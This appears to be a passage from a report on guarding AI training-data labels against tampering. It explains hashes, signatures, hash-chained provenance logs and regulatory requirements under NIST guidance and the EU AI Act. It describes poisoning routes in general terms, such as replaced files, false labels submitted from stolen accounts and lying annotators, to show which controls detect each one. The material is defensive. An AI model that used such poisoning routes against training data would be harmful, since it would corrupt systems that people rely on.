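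Anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who replaces the file might replace the recorded hash too. A digital signature guards against this. The contractor signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the developer checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the new hash.

A provenance record then lists every change to the file. If a reviewer later changes picture 412 to "wolf", the team saves a new version, and the reviewer signs an entry giving the date, the reason and the new hash. Each entry is also linked to the one before it. If eₖ is entry number k and H is the hash function, the link is

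hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ followed by eₖ).

If someone rewrites the third entry, h₃ changes, and so does every link after it. An insider with enough access could recalculate all the links, so somebody outside the team should keep a copy of the latest one.

The training software checks the records before each run. If the check fails, the agencies recommend stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

Preprocessing complicates this because resizing a picture changes its hash. The agencies advise teams to save any permanently altered version as a new entry that describes the change. Reviewers can then compare both versions.

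### What the records cannot show

A valid hash shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. If the label was already wrong then, the file will still pass the check.

| What happens | Does a hash reveal it? | Does a signature reveal it? | How a provenance record helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disk error changes some labels | Yes | Yes | Identifies the last good version |
| An intruder replaces the file and its hash | No | Yes, unless the intruder has the private key | Shows the hash of the genuine file |
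| Someone edits the annotators' instructions | Only if the instructions have a hash too | Only if someone signed the instructions | Shows the change, if it covers instructions |
| Someone submits false labels from a stolen account | No | No | Shows which account to investigate |
| An annotator lies or makes mistakes | No | No | Shows whose other labels to recheck |

A record of who supplied each label is most useful after a team has discovered a problem. If one annotator supplied 250 of the 50,000 labels and some of them turn out to be false, the team can recheck those 250 instead of the whole file. The team still has to find the first false label by other means, such as known-answer questions or repeated labelling. The record also lets the team use different annotators for the training and test sets, as Geva and colleagues recommend.

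A signature also identifies a person only if the team knows who holds the key. The agencies want each change signed by the person who made it. On a platform with thousands of temporary workers, the platform might sign for them, and a valid signature would then show only which account had submitted the label. Detailed records also create a privacy risk, as the exposed lists of Scale AI's workers showed. A team can reduce this risk by recording a number for each worker and storing the names separately.

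The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data contain no "known" compromised material. The word "known" limits this assurance, since a supplier can truthfully give it without ever looking for false labels.

### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

The US standards agency NIST published the current version of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It treats control over labels as a separate ability from control over the rest of the training data, so a team describing a threat can distinguish an annotator who can only mislabel pictures from a supplier who can alter the pictures but not their labels. The taxonomy also discusses defences and their limits, but it does not require anyone to use them.

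Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage how they prepare their data, including annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation. They must also look for biases and gaps. Their datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

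Annex IV of the Act also requires documentation of where the data came from and how the provider labelled and cleaned them. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. None of these provisions prescribes hashes, signatures or a particular error rate, so a provider has to decide what is adequate and be able to defend that decision.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. There is therefore no record of enforcement yet. Article 10 also may not directly cover much of the work at companies like Scale AI and Mercor, because that work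 goes into general-purpose chatbots, which have separate rules.

### Are the controls used, and do they work?

Hashes and signatures reliably detect changes made after they are created. If someone buys an expired web address and replaces a picture, the new picture will fail a hash check. So will a picture that the site's owner has merely compressed again, so a team that follows the advice to discard every mismatch will lose some good data. Hashes don't protect against last-minute Wikipedia edits, because the false text is already there when someone computes the hash.

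Little is known about whether annotation companies use these controls. The agencies give no figures on how many organisations follow their advice or whether those that do suffer less tampering. The leak at Scale AI happened because the company had left documents open to anyone with a link, not because cryptography failed, and the company dealt with it by changing a sharing setting.

The agencies acknowledge that filtering malicious data out of large collections is a "best-effort endeavor" and that they cannot yet prescribe exact methods. They suggest that suppliers provide test results to show how well their filters work. An annotation company could similarly plant a few hundred false labels in a copy of a dataset and report how many its reviewers found.
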